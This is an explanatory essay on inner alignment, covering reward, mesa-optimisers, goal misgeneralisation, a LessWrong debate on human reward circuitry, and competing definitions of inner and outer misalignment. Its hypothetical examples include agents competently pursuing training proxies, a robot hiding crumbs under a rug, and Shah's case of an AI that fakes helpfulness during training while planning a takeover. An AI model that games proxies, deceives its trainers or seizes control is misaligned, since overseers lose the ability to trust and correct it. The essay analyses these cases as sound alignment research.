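# Do inner-alignment arguments need a precise definition of reward?

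## What do reward and inner alignment mean?

Inner alignment is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Developers of modern AI systems choose a criterion and train the system until it scores well on it, rather than writing out the behaviour they want line by line. The inner alignment problem is that the trained system may pursue something other than what the criterion graded, as long as that other thing earned the same score during training. In reinforcement learning, one of the main branches of machine learning, the criterion is reward. Writers on inner alignment often also use the word for whatever grades the behaviour of people and animals as they learn.

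### Reinforcement learning in a small maze

Take a computer program, the agent, that moves through a maze one square at a time towards a door. At each time step it is in some *state*, here the square it occupies, and it takes an *action*, which is a move north, south, east or west. It chooses actions using its *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. The policy could be a table for a small maze, but in most current systems it is a neural network, a large mathematical function with numerical parameters that the training process adjusts. Each action is followed by a *reward*, a single number. Suppose the programmer has set the reward to −1 for a move that ends in an empty square and +10 for a move that ends at the door.

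One run from start to door is an *episode*. The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_0 = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

$R_1$ is the reward after the first action, $R_2$ the reward after the next, and so on. The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts three moves from the door and walks straight there collects −1, −1 and +10, so

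$$G_0 = -1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2.$$

A detour through two more empty squares lowers the return to about 3.1. The shorter path therefore has a higher return, even though nobody has told the agent anything about short paths.

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state onward under a given policy. For the agent that walks straight to the door, the starting square has a value of 6.2, the next square 8 and the last square before the door 10. A move can have a negative reward and still be the right one. The agent's first move loses a point, but it leads to a square with a higher value. An agent usually has to learn its value function from experience, and its estimates can be wrong, whereas the reward is whatever the programmer's rule outputs.

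Algorithms differ in how they use rewards to change a policy, but they generally make actions more likely when a high return follows. The learning algorithm receives the reward, but the policy does not need to take it as an input, as the essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* stresses.

Researchers in the field commonly describe the agent's goal as maximising expected return, and some hold the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number over time. It is harmless to define the problem this way, because the definition describes what a perfect solution would do. But saying that a particular trained network has this goal assumes what is in dispute in inner-alignment arguments. The LessWrong forum post *two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that a learned policy leads an agent to pursue from the success metric, which is the output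 of the reward function.

### Three things called "reward"

Even in the maze, "reward" can mean three things. The first is the rule, or *reward function*, which is the programmer's line of code that gives +10 for reaching the door and −1 for anything else. It assigns a number to every combination of state and action, including those the agent never tries. The second is the number the rule outputs at a given step. The third is the event that triggers that number, here reaching the door. Psychologists often use the word for events and objects, such as a piece of food that an animal will work for.

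The rule, the event and the number are easy to separate. If the programmer edits the rule, reaching the same door can bring +1 instead of +10. If a faulty sensor registers a door where there is only wall, the number appears without the event. The rule also covers squares in a far corner of the maze where no event has ever happened and no number has ever been produced.

So the phrase "an agent that seeks reward" is ambiguous. It could describe an agent that seeks doors, one that seeks high numbers in a particular place in the computer's memory, or one that does what the rule would favour, even in mazes the agent has never seen. All three make the same moves as long as the sensors work and the mazes are familiar. The word "reward" on its own best fits the number, because the learning process uses the number to strengthen or weaken behaviour.

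### Base objective and mesa-objective

The standard account of inner alignment comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper first distinguishes the purpose for which someone shaped a thing from any goal that the thing itself works towards. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap itself has no goal. The paper reserves the word *optimiser* for a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This definition depends on a system's inner workings, so behaviour alone does not establish whether the system is an optimiser.

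Training is a search of this kind, through possible settings of the network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimiser* and the criterion it selects by the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return. The search may find a network that itself runs a search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Such a network is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the criterion it picks by is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimiser happened to find that did well in training.

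Why would training produce a searcher at all? One reason is that a short search procedure can replace a long list of memorised responses. The other is variety, for which they offer a small model. Suppose a task comes in $N$ variants that each need a different policy, and the training process has $P$ units of optimisation to spend. If it spends $f(x)$ of them on a network that can do $x$ units of searching for itself, it has $(P - f(x))/N$ left for tuning the network to each variant, while the network brings its full $x$ to whichever variant it meets. The best $x$ is the one that maximises

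$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

One more unit of search is worth adding as long as it takes the training process less than $N$ units to produce, so a more varied task favours mesa-optimisation more strongly. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions and concede that the conditions under which mesa-optimisers arise are very poorly understood.

Their explanation of why good training performance does not determine the mesa-objective relies on much less. They imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. They compare this with a rule that gives 1 for reaching something red.

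| What the agent reaches | Rule "door" | Rule "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door (new maze) | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that is not a door (new maze) | 0 | 1 |

In training, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things make the same moves and earn the same return in every episode, so the base optimiser cannot use the score to choose between them. More episodes with red doors would not change this. Which agent training produces must depend on something else, such as the design of the network or the learning algorithm's bias towards simple solutions. According to *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, training often favours a simpler proxy that correlates closely with the reward.

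The difference shows when the doors turn blue. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent *robustly aligned* if it still goes to the door and *pseudo-aligned* if it goes just as skilfully to the red objects. Unlike an agent that bumps into walls in a new maze, a pseudo-aligned agent is still competent but uses its competence for something else. The reward function doesn't correct this, because the agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective once training has ended.

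They also define the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, but the brick's would be to behave exactly as that brick behaves, which explains nothing. Looking only at what a creature chooses may therefore not reveal what rewards it.

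Requiring an explicit inner search is strict, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that no general and precise definition of "optimiser" exists. A looser term, *learned goal*, covers whatever a trained system steers towards, with or without a search. Similarly, *outer criterion* covers whatever grades behaviour in training, whether one number or many signals. Inner misalignment is then a mismatch between the outer criterion and the learned goal, though some writers use the term differently. For example, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) records a use that covers any shortfall from the best possible solution to a perfectly specified objective.

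The inner alignment problem can also arise outside reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains it in terms of the cost function, the measure of error that training is meant to minimize, instead of reward. A model's own objective needs to agree with the cost function only on the training data, and this is also true of a model that learns to predict the next word of a text.

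### Outer and inner alignment on the road

*Outer alignment* concerns the step before inner alignment: whether the outer criterion expresses what the designers want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the true objective of autonomous driving as "drive safely and comfortably". Suppose a company has this objective but rewards its car only for arriving on time without a collision. A car that does so would receive full reward even if it braked violently at every light and threw its passengers about. The car is doing what it is rewarded for, but the reward function leaves out comfort. This is outer misalignment, and the company can fix it by writing a better reward function.

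Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. They give a simple example in which even a slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment.

Suppose, though, that the company gets the reward function exactly right, but trains the car on roads where the traffic ahead always drives well. A car that has learned to drive safely will score highly, but so will one that has learned to copy the vehicle in front. If the vehicle in front later runs a red light, the copying car will follow it. The reward function would have given this a low score, but it played no part in the car's decision. This is inner misalignment. Rewriting the reward function wouldn't help, because it was already right. The company would have done better to train the car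 among some bad drivers.

### The basic argument

Without the special vocabulary, the inner-alignment argument has four premises and a conclusion.

- **P1:** Training selects a system by the score that an outer criterion gives to its behaviour. In reinforcement learning that criterion is reward.
- **P2:** The score reflects only situations that occur in training.
- **P3:** Several different goals would earn equally high scores in those situations, and some of these goals conflict with the outer criterion in other situations.
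- **P4:** A capable system can come out of training with a learned goal that it pursues competently in new situations too.
- **Conclusion:** A system that scored well throughout training may competently pursue, in new situations, something that the outer criterion would grade badly.

The "may" means that the argument establishes only a possibility, not how often it comes true. P4 is the premise that most needs evidence. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues supported it with theory but had no clear cases, because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Hubinger's November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current large language models "pretty well aligned" but maintains the view in its title.

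Some steps of the argument depend on the meaning of "reward" more than others. P4 does not use the word. P1 uses it as little more than a label for whatever does the grading, and "cost function" would serve as well. P3 and the conclusion need a fuller definition, because they presuppose that the outer criterion also scores situations that never came up in training. The maze meets this requirement, since anyone can read the code and see that a blue door earns 1.

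Many inner-alignment arguments, however, use examples from people, who have no reward function written in code. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in people. He finds two requirements that are in tension. Reward should be a signal simple enough to be innate, so that it can drive learning, and it should also be what the person is ultimately trying to achieve. If nothing in a person meets both requirements, "reward" in an argument about people must refer to one or the other, or to something else, and it may be unclear which.

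## Why did a precise notion of human reward become a point of dispute?

Three writers encountered this ambiguity in a LessWrong comment thread and did not resolve it. Quintin Pope's answer started the thread. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory, an approach to AI alignment that stresses what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout and knew the theory from private drafts, defended it against Joe Collman, who was sceptical. The thread dates from late February 2022 or later, because another answer on the page mentions Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

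When a forum member asked readers for the most significant way they had changed their minds over the past year, Pope answered that he had become much more optimistic about alignment in the previous two weeks. He argued that human values come from an inner alignment failure and that, because only humans have human values, inner alignment failure is the only process that has ever produced them. He concluded that researchers should study how to cause a failure that leads to human-compatible values, instead of only trying to prevent failures. He admitted that his wording was somewhat sarcastic and that worries about inner alignment remained.

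Pope had two reasons for saying that human values come from a failure. People do not try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, both directly and through relatives. They also do not *wirehead*, or act directly on the reward signal, for example through an electrode in the brain, instead of on the things that normally cause it. The first reason compares people with evolution, and the second compares them with their own reward circuitry.

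Collman objected that a process that has produced human values once may well not do so again, just as a gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire another but shouldn't be expected to hit the first. Turner agreed that evolution would usually produce different values, but he was more interested in how a person's reward circuitry shapes that person's values during life. Collman then asked what inner alignment failure could mean for an individual, and what defines the goal that the person should have learned.

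### A brain that grades behaviour

Turner answered that the brain does the grading. Its innate reward circuitry, which he called a steering system, gives a reward whenever certain built-in conditions hold. He distinguished this system's signals from the errors by which the brain learns to predict what it will sense. The system's signals strengthen some behaviours and favour some plans over others, so together they make up an outer criterion. Turner cited Wikipedia's article on the human reward system and a post by the researcher Steve Byrnes, and he was puzzled that Collman doubted this.

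Turner continued that some people are hedonists, but many are not. Anyone who does not want to wirehead is not trying to maximise the steering system's score, so something else must be guiding their decisions. Turner called this an inner alignment failure.

Turner granted that the brain does not contain a reward function that outputs a single number, but he thought this made no difference. If inner-alignment arguments applied only to single-number criteria, developers could solve the whole problem by splitting the reward into several signals, which he called absurd. The maze with red doors supports his point. Suppose the programmer replaces the reward with one signal for reaching a door and another for bumping into a wall. As long as every door in training is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things still get the same feedback on both signals.

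The refusal to wirehead is weaker evidence than Turner took it to be. Someone who cared only about total reward over a lifetime might still refuse the electrode if life under stimulation would be short or would leave them helpless. So the refusal doesn't show that a person is pursuing something other than reward unless we also know why they refuse. Most people's reasons probably have nothing to do with such a calculation, and many would refuse even if long and safe stimulation were guaranteed. That favours Turner, but it is a claim about people's motives and doesn't follow from the refusal alone.

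### What would a person's reward have to resemble?

Collman accepted that the brain grades behaviour along several dimensions, but denied that anything in a person mirrors the reward of a reinforcement-learning agent. People take in a lot of input, have impressions, feelings and thoughts, and then act. We could call some simple part of this "a reward", but he questioned what would justify calling it *the* reward.

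Training pushes an artificial agent towards the highest return, or total discounted reward. According to Collman, the brain neither maximises total reward nor tries to, and evolution did not shape it on the assumption that it would. If people turn out not to pursue what we have labelled "reward", he thought we should conclude that we chose the wrong label, not that people are misaligned.

Collman added that evolution had already shaped reward signals around how people actually respond to them. If a liking for sugar had led children to eat nothing else, for example, it would have harmed them, and natural selection would probably have weakened it. Selection instead favoured signals that raised fitness given what children did. In his view, these signals only had to work, and nobody designed them to be maximised. He found it strange to call people misaligned with an objective that nothing and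 nobody was aiming for.

Turner replied that Collman's objection was part of his own argument but did not affect the claim he was making. Turner is right if inner misalignment is a mismatch between whatever grades behaviour and what the learner pursues, because the origin of the grader then does not matter. Collman's objection is stronger against the word "failure", which suggests that people were meant to maximise their reward. If nobody meant them to, it is unclear what has failed.

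Collman also looked for a quantity that the brain does maximise. His candidate was "in-the-moment reward". Someone who works instead of having fun does so because the thought of working was more rewarding just then, and someone who refuses to wirehead finds the thought of wireheading unpleasant. But he saw no way to measure this kind of reward except by looking at what the person does:

$$r(x) > r(y) \quad \text{exactly when the person does } x \text{ rather than } y.$$

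Collman remarked that talk of misalignment would be more useful with a "crisp and clear mechanistic notion" of human reward, and Turner answered that the argument works without one. Collman gave in-the-moment reward as an example of what we are left with if we lack such a notion. By this definition nobody can fail to maximise reward, since a monk who fasts and a glutton who never stops eating both do it perfectly. Collman called the idea essentially vacuous. Critics have similarly called definitions of reward in psychology circular.

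Turner pointed to inherited circuitry and never inferred rewards from choices, so the example does not refute him. A researcher could in principle record the activity of such circuitry whatever the person chose. Neuroscientists would have to determine whether the brain contains a signal that fits his description.

### The sugar circuit

The two then disagreed about what objective a reward circuit encodes. Collman said it was "whatever behaviour the steering system tends to produce". In an artificial agent, he said, this is close to maximising the score, because engineers design the system to steer towards a high total reward. Other steering systems may choose between plans by a different rule. Collman thought it silly to call their behaviour misaligned if it does not maximise total reward, since that is just how they work.

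Turner answered by supposing that his brain has a crude sugar circuit, which activates when he is hungry and his taste buds send the right signal. If only lollipops activate it while his values are forming, he will learn to like licking lollipops. If only chocolate or electrical stimulation of his taste buds activates it, he will learn to like that instead. He thought the objective that the circuit encodes is to maximise its own activations, not to lick lollipops.

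| What sets off the circuit in childhood | What the person learns to like | The circuit's objective according to Turner | The circuit's objective as resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lollipops | Licking lollipops | Its own activation | Licking lollipops |
| Chocolate | Eating chocolate | Its own activation | Eating chocolate |
| Electrical stimulation | Electrical stimulation | Its own activation | Electrical stimulation |

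If the objective is the behaviour that results, as in the last column, the same inherited circuit has three different objectives, depending on which sweets were in the house. The second and last columns also match in every row, so misalignment can never occur under this definition. The claim that people are aligned with their reward circuitry then becomes as empty as the claim that they maximise in-the-moment reward.

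Turner's reading allows for misalignment. Suppose chocolate would activate the circuit more strongly than lollipops do. A person who grew up with lollipops and turns down chocolate for another lollipop is then pursuing something other than the circuit's objective.

But his reading also has odd results. The circuit activates only when the child is hungry, so by its standard the best policy is to stay hungry and taste sweet things without swallowing them, and a child who eats until she is full has done badly. It is hard to see why this should be the standard for the child's behaviour, since her parents do not want it, evolution did not select for it, and she has never thought of it. Collman did not discuss hunger, but he was objecting to this kind of standard.

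After reading the example, Collman conceded that he had probably missed Turner's point. He seemed to have been describing the steering system after learning, when any misalignment would already be part of the result. He kept his formula but applied it to the original steering system, before learning. He thought the result then depends on which courses of action the learner tries, which he called the "sampling of trajectories". A person who tried everything many times, including electrodes, might end up maximising the circuit's activation. People have no mechanism that makes them explore in this way, and no selection pressure favoured one, so Collman did not expect them to become reward maximisers, however long they went on learning.

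### Collman's two conditions

From this he drew two conditions for speaking of inner misalignment, where $x$ is a system and $y$ is some quantity:

1. Under the learning conditions, we expect $x$ to maximise $y$ in the limit, that is, if learning goes on long enough.
2. $x$ does not robustly learn to pursue $y$ but learns a proxy for it, so that under different conditions $x$ no longer maximises $y$.

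The pseudo-aligned maze agent meets both conditions, because we expect it to maximise the return with enough episodes, and it stops doing so when the doors turn blue. According to Collman, people fail condition 1 if $y$ is their total reward, so their refusal to wirehead is not a case of inner misalignment.

Turner had already pointed out that a reinforcement-learning agent need not maximise reward or even try to. He allowed two exceptions: an agent that has converged in line with a mathematical guarantee, and an agent that plans by brute force to maximise reward over its whole time horizon. Such guarantees typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which is unrealistic for a large system. If condition 1 requires a guarantee of this kind, it excludes many of the AI systems that people worry about, along with the humans.

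It could also mean only that the system comes to score very well in the situations it meets while learning. AI systems can do this, but perhaps people can too. Someone who grows up with nothing sweet except lollipops, and who licks one whenever she is hungry, may score about as well on her sugar circuit as her surroundings allow. It is therefore doubtful that condition 1 separates people from AI systems in the way Collman wanted.

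The conditions also do not define $y$. In the mazes with red doors, the rules "door" and "red" give the same scores. If $y$ is the score under the rule "red", an agent that has properly learned to seek doors meets both conditions and counts as misaligned. We can reject this choice of $y$ for the maze because the programmer's code settles which rule is the outer criterion. For people we would need something else to settle it, so Collman's early question about what defines an individual's goal also applies to his own test.

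Collman's comment with the two conditions is the last in the exchange. In it, he guessed that the dispute did not matter much to Pope and Turner's broader points, except that "inner alignment failure" may not be the best description. He had marked one of his earlier comments as "at least mildly confused". Turner said that he had failed to communicate his main point, and he sent Collman a private document explaining his views.

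Collman was probably right that much of the theory would still hold under a different name. Turner described human values as the result of bargains between many fairly simple brain circuits that care about different things. He imagined a version of yourself who had grown up with the internal rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He thought the two of you would mostly get along, and could agree to have bunnies in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another. Whether he is right depends on how rewards shape values, not on whether we call the result misaligned.

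### Four things that a precise notion could mean

Turner and Collman talked past each other partly because a request for a precise notion of reward can ask for at least four things.

One question is *location*, or which part of the system is the reward. In the sugar example, it could be the sugar on the tongue, the signal from the taste buds, or the activation of the circuit. Electrically stimulating the taste buds would produce real reward if the reward is the activation, but only an imitation if it is the sugar. Collman raised this question when he doubted that any simple part of a person deserved to be called the reward. Turner thought it enough to point to the inherited circuitry, without saying exactly where it begins and ends.

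Turner seems to have thought Collman was asking about the form of the reward, meaning whether it is a single number. He answered that question well, but Collman said that his objection was different. Form can still matter when we want to say that someone is doing badly by the criterion. Suppose a lollipop scores better than an apple for sweetness but worse for toothache. We cannot tell from these two signals alone whether the criterion favours the lollipop or the apple. We need either a way to weigh the signals or a case in which one option is worse on all of them.

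*Independence* means that we can measure the reward separately from the choices it explains. Collman found that in-the-moment reward lacked this independence. Turner assumed that reward had it, since the circuitry he had in mind exists and responds regardless of what a person decides. If neuroscientists could not identify such circuitry, the same objection would apply to his position.

The deepest disagreement was about *extension*, or how the reward applies to situations outside training. Few people grow up with an electrode in their brain, so Turner's claim that those who refuse one are misaligned depends on how the outer criterion applies to a situation they have never been in. He said that the argument needed no precise notion of reward, but he relied on an answer to this question. The answer could be rough, because we can expect direct stimulation to activate a reward circuit strongly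 without having a map of the circuit. Collman could have agreed about the activation, but he denied that the circuit's objective was to maximize it, and a better map would not necessarily settle that disagreement.

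## What does each definition of inner misalignment need to know about reward?

Turner and Collman never agreed on a definition of inner misalignment. Turner compared what a person pursues with what the person's reward circuitry strengthens, while Collman also required that the learner be heading for maximum reward. Researchers have proposed several other definitions, with very different requirements for reward. Some can be applied only if the reward function covers situations that never came up in training, while one can be used to classify a system as misaligned without any reference to reward.

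### Scoring behaviour in a new situation

In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo starts with a behavioural definition. A developer trains a policy until it earns high reward, then moves it to a different environment without further training. If the policy acts incompetently there, it has a capability problem, and if it competently does what people want, it is aligned. If it competently does something undesirable, Ngo applies the original reward function to that behaviour. A high score means the misalignment is outer, because the function rewards something bad, and a low score means it is inner.

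All four requirements on reward apply to this definition. We have to know which function is the original one (location), and "high" and "low" need a single scale (form). The score must not come from the behaviour itself, or every competent policy would score high automatically (independence). The function also has to give a score in an environment where nobody has used it (extension).

Ngo points out the last requirement himself. It causes little trouble when a Go program that trained against another program plays a human, because what counts as winning hasn't changed. But when a policy moves from a simulation to the real world, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, which makes the distinction between inner and outer misalignment less clear. He thinks we should worry most about policies that stay competent after such large changes.

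*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a similar requirement. One of its conditions is that some proxy reward correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it in testing. Both functions must therefore be defined wherever they diverge. The paper treats this condition as easy to meet, because proxies are common in complex environments. Whether a system learns one depends mostly on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its learning algorithm to favor some solutions over others.

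"Competent" is also hard to define. As a reader of Ngo's essay noted, it can't mean "earning high reward", because an inner-misaligned policy earns low reward, and it can't mean "doing what people want" either. Another reader suggested that a competent policy is one that earns high reward under some *reasonable* reward function. The word "reasonable" is needed because any policy is optimal under some reward function. So Ngo's behavioural definition depends both on the original reward function and on a judgement about which other reward functions are reasonable.

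### One robot, two reward functions

Much depends on extension. For example, suppose a company trains a robot to clean floors, and every training room has a bare floor with ten crumbs on it. One possible reward function counts the crumbs in the robot's bin. Another counts the crumbs that are no longer visible.

| Situation | What the robot does | Reward for crumbs in the bin | Reward for crumbs out of sight |
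|---|---|---|---|
| Training: bare floor | Bins all 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training: bare floor | Bins 6, leaves 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Training: bare floor | Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| New room: floor with a rug | Sweeps all 10 under the rug | 0 | 10 |

The training rooms have bare floors, where crumbs can only disappear into the bin, so the two functions give the same score in every training room. In the new room, the robot skilfully does something its owners do not want. If the original function counted crumbs in the bin, the robot scores 0 and its behaviour is inner misalignment. If the function counted crumbs out of sight, the robot gets the maximum score and the same behaviour is outer misalignment.

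The robot itself is identical in both cases. Write $D$ for the training record, which lists each situation $s$, the action $a$ and the reward $r$ that followed, and write $L$ for the learning algorithm:

$$D = \{(s_1, a_1, r_1), (s_2, a_2, r_2), \dots\}, \qquad \pi = L(D).$$

Whichever function the company uses, training starts from the same network, the same number follows each action, and the algorithm makes the same adjustment. If the random choices are also the same, the resulting policy $\pi$ is the same. A definition based only on $D$ and $\pi$ must therefore give the same verdict for both functions. A definition can give different verdicts, as Ngo's behavioural definition does, only if it uses the reward function's value for some situation outside $D$.

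If the reward is written in code, we can check whether the program measures what is in the bin or the visible crumbs. Suppose the owner watches from the doorway and types in a number after each room, and so far he has typed 10, 6 and 0. In the room with the rug, he would probably type 10 if he stayed in the doorway and 0 if somebody lifted the rug for him. We can't tell from anything he did in training whether his "real" reward function gives that room 10 or 0. Some writers extend the training reward in whatever way is most natural, which doesn't settle this case because both ways seem natural.

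*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes the difference between the rooms. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there does not discourage pursuing the proxy. In a *distinguishing* level, some policies pursue the proxy at the expense of the true goal, and training discourages them. If the proxy goal is to keep crumbs out of sight, the rooms with bare floors are non-distinguishing and the room with the rug is distinguishing. Adding rooms with rugs to the training set would affect what the robot learns. It would also settle the question about the owner, because he would have to type something.

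### The pull-request quiz

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, found that his colleagues gave inconsistent answers to a case of this kind. In the case, an AI system writes *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code, to people's specifications. Human programmers review each one, and if it is useful, they merge it into the code and the AI gets a reward. Their judgments are always correct during training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

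A longer version adds that the AI noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers, while already planning to take over the world.

Shah gave both versions to more than ten full-time alignment researchers and reported the results in January 2023. A majority classified the short version as outer misalignment, and almost everyone classified the long version as inner misalignment. He argued that this can't be right because the long version only adds information to the short one. If the added fact makes the failure clearly one of inner misalignment, the short version should be classified as inner misalignment or at least as ambiguous.

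The researchers might have meant only that the short version was *probably* outer. Shah doubted this because he expected most of them to find the deception fairly likely after hearing the short version, though one reader replied that "probably outer" was roughly his reasoning. Shah suspected instead that people answered "outer" when the story described only the training process and "inner" when it described the AI's thinking. That is a poor way to sort failures, because in most of them a training process produces a bad model whose thinking then leads to harm. He was less sure that researchers are confused when they have time to think, because the participants changed their minds quickly in discussion.

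Under what Shah calls an *objective-based* definition, which resembles Ngo's behavioural one, knowing all the facts would not settle whether a failure is inner or outer misalignment. The definition compares the objective that designers have in mind, the objective they use to build the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a gap between the first two, and inner misalignment is a gap between the last two. The answer therefore depends on which objective we say the designers used. The AI on the farms fails if that objective was how well a change implements the feature, as judged by a programmer, but does superbly if it was the probability that a programmer merges the change. One reader preferred to identify the reward with the physical process that ends in a click on the merge button, which is a choice about where the reward is located. He considered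 the reward badly specified in both versions.

According to Shah, we do not know what rewards people would have given in situations that never occurred, so we have to choose a counterfactual before we can classify anything. He made an exception for simple games in which a program computes the reward.

Another reader thought Shah had misdiagnosed the problem, because we can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward function on the new case or asking the people who gave the feedback. But a reward that nobody gave in training didn't influence the final model, so he thought it made no sense to classify the model's failures by that reward. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to distrust the objective-based definition.

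The robot example partly supports this objection. If the company changed its function to reward crumbs in the bin instead of crumbs out of sight, but still trained only on bare floors, it would get the same robot. The value the function assigns to crumbs under the rug therefore can't explain why the robot hides them there, and correcting that value would not repair the robot. We can still use it to judge whether the robot is doing what the function scores highly. Similarly, a driver abroad who breaks a rule he has never heard of has still broken it, even though the rule didn't influence his driving. Turner's claim that people who refuse to wirehead are misaligned is descriptive in the same way, so the objection doesn't defeat it, but does limit what we could conclude from it about causes.

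### Grading only the feedback in training

Shah also considered a *generalisation-based* definition, which doesn't depend on rewards for new situations. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the learned program behaves badly elsewhere. The owner's 10, 6 and 0 were all correct, so the robot is inner-misaligned whatever he would have typed about the rug. As with the self-driving car, designers can respond to an outer failure by improving the feedback, and to an inner one by training on more varied situations.

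It needs a definition of "good feedback" instead. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not rewarding bad ones, both versions of the pull-request story are inner misalignment, because the programmers merged only useful changes. If good feedback must reward only outputs that the AI chose for the right reasons, the long version becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded useful changes that were meant to trick them, and the short version is ambiguous. The verdict still depends on which standard we choose, but we can state that standard in advance without guessing what anyone would have said about farms.

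Some extension is still needed. To judge whether a feedback process is good, we may need to know how it would have scored actions that the system could have taken in its training situations but didn't. Shah's example is a pull request that leaves out a feature to avoid a security hole. This extension is much smaller than one that covers farms.

The definition is harder to apply when only some of the feedback is wrong. If the robot trained in 1,000 rooms, and in two of them the owner typed 10 after it had kicked the crumbs behind a radiator, the definition does not settle whether two mistakes are enough to make the later failure with the rug an outer one. Shah concluded that researchers should stop sorting every failure into inner or outer. He preferred to talk directly about things like the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data.

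Steven Byrnes, whose post on the brain Turner had cited in the thread, defends a limited form of the distinction. He supposes that a programmer writes a reward function hoping to get an AI that tries to do X, but gets one that tries to do something else. If the reward depends only on outward behaviour, this can happen in two ways. In what Byrnes calls outer misalignment, the AI was rewarded when it did the wrong thing or penalised when it did the right thing. In what he calls inner misalignment, it was rewarded when it did the right thing for the wrong reasons, or penalised when it acted for the right reasons.

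He keeps the two apart for a practical reason. Suppose the reward function already gives points exactly to the extent that the AI's behaviour amounts to doing X. Any other function of outward behaviour will then sometimes give points for the wrong behaviour or withhold them for the right one, which would probably make things worse. A programmer in this position should change something other than the reward, such as the training environment. Byrnes classifies both versions of the pull-request story as inner misalignment because the AI never got a reward in training when it acted against the programmers' wishes.

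The argument assumes that reward depends only on outward behaviour, as Byrnes says in *Reward Function Design* (2025). He calls such rewards *behaviourist* and thinks that almost all reward functions in the AI literature are of this type. A reward function that also responds to the system's thoughts can penalise good behaviour done for bad reasons, which makes the distinction much less useful. Byrnes believes that this happens in people, whose social drives he thinks depend partly on their own thoughts. If he is right, his defence applies better to most present AI training than to the human case that Turner and Collman were discussing.

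Even in AI, the distinction need not divide the work into two tasks. Turner later argued against first capturing what we want in a training objective and then getting the AI to care only about that objective. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises his complaint that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Byrnes also denies that the two halves need separate solutions. He hopes for tools that connect a designer's intentions directly to the AI's goals, such as methods for reading what a network represents.

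### Wrong rewards or inductive biases

In his second attempt, Framing 1.5, Ngo accounts for the fact that a model can't be influenced by rewards it was never given. The policy isn't trained in the new environment, so its behaviour there depends on the rewards it received earlier and how it generalises from them. Ngo calls a failure outer if incorrect training rewards mainly caused it, and inner if inductive biases did.

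Both contribute to everything a policy does, so he suggests measuring how much we would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. In the example of the 1,000 rooms, if the company corrects the rewards for the two mistakes with the radiator to 0, retrains the robot, and finds that it now leaves the rug alone, the failure was outer. If the robot sweeps crumbs under the rug even after large changes to the rewards, its inductive biases caused the behaviour and the failure was inner.

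This definition requires a record of the rewards the system actually received, so location and independence still matter. The reward function doesn't have to cover the new situation, but we need to know what a different training run would have produced. Researchers can find this out for a small network by training it again, but they can't repeat a person's childhood. The definition also relies on somebody's standard for which rewards were "incorrect". Shah considered it an intuitive improvement on the other two definitions but found it hard to make precise, because a failure often has no single root cause.

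Oddly, this means a failure's classification can change as technology improves. If researchers learn to reward networks for what happens inside them, they can prevent more failures by changing the rewards, and those failures will count as outer misalignment. Ngo sees this as an advantage because it makes a failure more visible and so easier to fix.

### Behaviour or mechanism

In February 2023 Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, used Ngo's essay to illustrate the distinction between *behavioural* definitions, which classify things by what we can observe from outside, and *mechanistic* definitions, which classify them by how they work inside. For example, a behavioural definition of fire is the hot, orange thing that people cook with. People once defined it mechanistically as the escape of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, but they could still recognise fires by the behavioural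 definition. A correct mechanistic definition, however, lets us predict much more about what will happen in new circumstances.

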